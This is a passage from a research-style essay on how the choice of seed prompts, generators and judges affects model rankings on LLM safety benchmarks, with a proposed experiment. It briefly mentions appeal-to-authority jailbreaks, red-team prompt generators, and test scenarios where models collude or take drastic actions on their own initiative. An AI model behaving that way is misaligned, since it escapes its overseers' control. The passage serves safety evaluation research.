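Finally, mutations make up 938 of the 1,768 requests, and mutation can create false failures. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, made 1,836 variations on 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench and gave them to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original prompt but complied with a variation. People checked these cases and confirmed only 19. In the rest, either the variation had lost the original's harmful intent or the reply didn't comply.

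However, mutation doesn't seem to explain the new ranking in *SSP-Bench*. The 830 requests without mutations gave a tau of 0.732 against the older refusal tests, and the mutated ones gave 0.735. The other differences remain possible causes, and Deniz and colleagues' results can't separate their effects.

### Two models whose order depends on the subject

A more useful comparison for the question of seeds is one between kinds of harm within the new test. Here the generator, selection rules and scorer are the same, and the subject is the main thing that varies. These are the shares of unsafe replies from two of the models:

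| Kind of request | GPT-4o | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 42.1% | 15.8% |
| Hate and harassment | 13.6% | 27.6% |
| Sexual content | 29.1% | 46.6% |
| All requests | 32.0% | 31.2% |

GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 look equally safe overall, but Grok 4.1 looks much safer on illegal activity and GPT-4o looks much safer on hate and sexual content. In a test with only illegal activity and hate, Grok 4.1 would look safer if illegal activity made up more than about 35% of the requests. A developer's choice of seeds could easily move that share across 35% and reverse the ranking, as in the earlier example of two imaginary models.

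No mix of these subjects would do the same for the models at the two ends. In every category, the rate was at most 2% for gpt-oss-120b and at least 24% for Llama 3.3-70B. A subject missing from the whole test could still change this result, but only if it were very unlike the rest.

### New requests for the same categories

Changing the prompts can also change how models rank, even when the topics stay almost the same. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) updates a 2024 benchmark whose 314 risk categories come from government and company policies. The new version keeps these categories, adds 21 from recent regulations, and replaces every prompt. To vary the style, the system gives the generator a randomly chosen description of a person for each prompt. A second model criticises each draft, which is then revised once or twice.

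Naphade used the same judge to score 14 models on the English prompts in both versions. The new prompts lowered the average safety score by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.20 and Kimi K2's by 0.19, while Llama 3.3-70B's rose by 0.03.

The published scores give a Kendall's tau of about 0.67 between the model rankings on the two versions. This overstates the agreement because it includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both models scored a perfect 1 on both versions, but on the new one, filters outside the models blocked every prompt. Without these two, tau is about 0.55, and 15 of the 66 remaining pairs of models changed order. Kimi K2 fell from second to seventh among the 12 remaining models.

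Some of these swaps could be due to chance. The new scores come from 670 English prompts, which gives a margin of error of up to about ±0.04, and five of the models scored between 0.61 and 0.65. The drops for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 are too large to be explained by chance.

*AIR-BENCH Live* does not isolate the effect of new seeds either. Half of the new prompts begin with an appeal to authority, a simple jailbreak technique that some models may resist better than others. The generator and its instructions are also new. The old prompts had been public since 2024, so some models may have been trained on them.

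The comparison is still informative because the topic list barely changed, yet the models' rankings shifted about as much as they did in *SSP-Bench*, where the source was new. A developer who finds a tau of 0.67 after changing the seeds therefore can't assume that the seeds caused the shift. Even a complete list of topics doesn't determine how models rank, since two sets of requests for the same topics can produce different rankings.

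The choice of requests probably matters more for some harms than for others. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models separately on each kind of harm and compared the rankings across benchmarks. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but only 0.29 for privacy and 0.37 for political campaigning. Differences between the scorers could explain part of this gap. The requests may also contribute, since one set of fraud requests plausibly serves about as well as another, while privacy questions vary much more in what they ask and in whether a model should answer. If so, a team with time for only a few extra seeds would do better to write them about privacy or politics than about fraud.

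### Examples and settings in Bloom

The seed in Bloom, Anthropic's evaluation tool, is a whole configuration file, so it is fairly easy to change one part at a time. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports several such experiments. None uses an ordinary set of harmful requests, but one is the closest available test of how the number of examples affects a ranking.

The experiment on political bias examined only the generated questions. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 100 political scenarios, first without examples and then with two, one from each side of American politics. The examples made the questions more politically charged in both directions, but didn't make them more likely to be about the examples' topics. One reason may be that Bloom's standard instructions tell the model not to fixate on the examples. This supports the findings from instruction generation, where the generated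 instructions often covered different subjects from their seeds but kept other features.

Changing the model that wrote the scenarios had effects at least as large. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant, and GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones. No version produced many questions about cultural issues. This is a small example of a gap that changing the generator didn't expose. Gupta and colleagues could see it only because they had listed culture as a question type in advance.

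Their next experiment tested whether example transcripts affect Bloom's verdict on a model. They used instructions to give a model one of ten unusual traits, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, and checked whether Bloom could tell the altered model from the normal one. It succeeded for nine of the ten traits, with or without the transcripts. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model also showed at a high rate.

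This result is reassuring, but the task was easy. The altered models were explicitly told to show the trait, so the differences were large. Every version of the test also included a written description of the trait, so even a test without examples had a seed. The experiment gives little evidence about whether examples would change the ranking of two ordinary models that behave similarly.

Gupta and colleagues came closer to testing whether new seeds change the verdict when they used Bloom to measure self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour its own work when judging. Given four example transcripts, Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation. Because the examples imitated that evaluation, the match shows that Bloom can reproduce a known test, but not that different seeds would produce the same ranking.

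Gupta and colleagues then varied the number of examples from zero to four. The first example raised the measured bias, and each further example raised it by less. Without examples, the generator chose a different format, such as ranking three anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method like Claude's. They consider this format valid too, but it produced less of the behaviour. A single example therefore changed both the kind of test and the absolute score.

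Gupta and colleagues describe the rankings as "mostly robust" to the number of examples. They used Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. W was 0.66 for the number of examples, 0.63 for conversation length and 0.38 for how much reasoning the evaluating model did.

A W of 0.66 is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every configuration. If one of four models always ranks last and the other three are in random order, five rankings will have an average W of 0.68. The result is compatible with no agreement about the other three models. This fits the usual pattern, in which a model that stands out keeps its rank and those in the middle change order. The examples were also very similar to one another, so the experiment tests more seeds of the same kind rather than a wider range.

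Bloom also has a diversity setting, which controls how many distinct scenarios a test contains. With a diversity of 0.2 and 50 test conversations, the generator writes ten scenarios and four variants of each, for 50 in total. By the formula for clustered items, a correlation of 0.5 within each group of five would make these 50 conversations equivalent to about 17 independent ones. A judging model rated the tests as more diverse when the setting was higher, so the setting works as intended. Gupta and colleagues checked this on only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the result can't show whether low diversity changes how models rank.

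### Petri's 70 new scenarios

The published results for Petri 2.0, Anthropic's auditing tool, don't show whether its new seeds changed the verdict on any model. Anthropic added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181, covering situations such as collusion between AI systems and conflicts between professional duty and ethics. It published results for current models on the full library but didn't compare the rankings with and without the additions.

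The release does compare the effects of two other changes. Anthropic rewrote many older scenarios to make them more realistic and added a classifier that blocks implausible moves by the auditing model. The comparison covers ten models and leaves out the 70 new scenarios. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, especially with both changes. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that the temptations had become less prominent and that some models missed them. Rewriting a seed can therefore change a score by making the test easier to pass by accident.

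Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could trigger each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary", and advises readers to compare models instead. This works less well when models fail on different scenarios, as GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 do above, than when they fail on the same ones, because the mix of scenarios then affects the models' relative scores too.

Anthropic could check this without running new tests. Each scenario produces its own conversations, so Anthropic could calculate one ranking of the models from the 111 older scenarios and another from the 70 new ones. If these rankings differed more than rankings from two random halves of the library do, the new scenarios would have added something that matters for comparing models.

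### How these effects compare with other noise

A change of seeds matters in practice only if its effect is noticeable next to other factors that change a score, such as the wording of the judge's instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, one model judged the same replies to 400 HarmBench requests under 12 sets of instructions that defined harm the same way. The rankings of the six tested models (average tau 0.89) were more stable than their rates of harmful replies. DeepSeek V3 almost always ranked as the least safe and MiniMax M2 as the safest, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often swapped places. When the judging model also varied, tau fell to 0.74.

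The ranking results from the different studies can be put side by side:

| What changed | Tau between rankings |
|---|---|
| A new run from the same source (Deniz and colleagues) | 0.93 |
| The three models that steer generation (Deniz and colleagues) | 0.93 |
| The wording of the judge's instructions (*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*) | 0.89 |
| The wording and the judging model (*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*) | 0.74 |
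| Source, selection and scorer, compared with older refusal tests (Deniz and colleagues) | 0.67 |
| Prompts and method of generation, with nearly the same categories (Naphade) | 0.67, or 0.55 without the two blocked models |

The comparison is rough, because tau depends on how far apart the models are and each study used different models. Still, replacing the test material reordered models more than rewording the judge's instructions did, and somewhat more than changing the judge as well. The last two rows combine several changes, so they suggest an upper limit for the effect of seeds in those studies rather than an estimate of it.

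The scorer also affects how much new seeds can change the measured results. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, the unsafe-response rate varied least between prompt sets under JailbreakBench's strict scorer, with an average standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, compared with 14.2 under StrongREJECT's scorer. An evaluator using a strict scorer might add new seeds, see little change, and conclude too quickly that the old ones were good enough.

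Randomness in the tested model's replies is a smaller concern for rankings. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four small models on 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, running each request 20 times per model with different sampling settings. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the reply changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. For one model, a single reply matched the most common result for the same request 92.5% of the time.

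Larsen didn't test whether this random variation changes the order of models, but most of it should average out over a large set. Even if a quarter of 520 requests each had a 50% chance of getting an unsafe response, the standard deviation of the unsafe-response rate would be about 1.1 percentage points. That could swap two models with nearly equal scores, but it is too small to produce a drop of 19 or 20 points like those in *AIR-BENCH Live*.

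The choice of seeds also affects noise, because some subjects give less stable results than others. Requests about copyright were by far the least stable in Larsen's study, with 89% falling below his threshold for a stable result. Copyright was also the category most sensitive to the judge's instructions, with a swing of 39.6 points, compared with none for harassment. A team that writes many seeds about song lyrics and book chapters will therefore get a noisier benchmark than one that writes about bombs.

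Benchmarks with different purposes can rank models so differently that they agree no more than chance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 12 models on four tests of AI agents and reports a Kendall's W of 0.10, no better than random rankings. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the tests and the safest on a third. The tests measure different abilities, including whether an agent agrees to harmful tasks and whether an attacker can hijack it, so their disagreement doesn't show whether narrow seeds affect rankings.

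### The experiment nobody has published

Developers have varied the seeds of systems that write harmful prompts, but no published study appears to change only the seeds and then compare the verdicts on several models. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) tried different starting sets and concluded that its attack method worked well with all of them. *SEAS* (2024) measured how similar the generated prompts were and attributed most of the variety to repeated updates of the generator. *FLIRT* (2023) describes tests with different numbers and sets of seeds against an image generator. All three examine how well an attack works or how varied its output is, so they don't show whether different seeds would change how an evaluator ranks models.

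The missing experiment should separate four influences on a model's unsafe-response rate:

rate = model's average + difficulty of the seed set + model-by-seed effect + noise between runs

If one team's seeds produce requests that are equally harder for every model, only the second term changes, which shifts absolute scores without changing the models' ranking. The third term matters most for rankings. It is large when one team's seeds expose more failures in model A and another team's expose more in model B, as with illegal activity and hate in the table above.

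One design that would measure all four looks like this:

1. Four teams each write 50 harmful requests without seeing one another's work. A fifth group writes 200 more from logs, incident records and interviews with specialists, and nobody uses these as seeds.
2. The researchers make nine seed sets: each team's 50, a random ten from each team, and all 200 together.
3. From each seed set, they generate three tests of 520 requests with the same generator, prompt and duplicate filter. They don't select requests by how models respond.
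4. About 20 models answer all 27 tests and the 200 reserved requests. Most of the models should have similar safety records, since the order of very safe and very unsafe models rarely changes.
5. The same scorer judges every reply, and people check a sample from each test.

The effect of the seeds can be measured by comparing how well model rankings agree when two tests use the same team's seeds and when they use different teams' seeds. Tests from the same seeds differ only through noise between runs, so any further drop in agreement between teams comes from the seeds. If tau is 0.93 within teams, a value of 0.92 between teams would mean that the choice of seeds hardly matters, while 0.75 would mean that it matters about as much as the wording and choice of the judge. The sets of ten, 50 and 200 seeds would show whether using more seeds brings the rankings closer together.

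The 200 reserved requests are meant to catch gaps that the four teams or the generator share. If all 27 tests rank the models the same way but the reserved set ranks them differently, adding seeds of the same kind won't help. Developers' own safety claims would be a useful source for some of these requests. Moshood and colleagues found 29 claims in two system cards that were testable with prompts, but the SORRY-Bench prompts they used were relevant to only 17.

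Generating the 14,040 requests in the 27 tests would cost about $7 at the price Lingo and Chhajer paid. Twenty models would give about 285,000 replies, so most of the computing budget would go on answering and scoring. A smaller version could take one team's 50 seeds and replace every seed about one subject, such as stalking, with seeds about the set's other subjects. It would then rank the models on benchmarks made from the original and altered seeds, and on a separate set of stalking requests. If the original benchmark's ranking is closer to the stalking ranking than the altered benchmark's is, the few stalking seeds were affecting the verdict.
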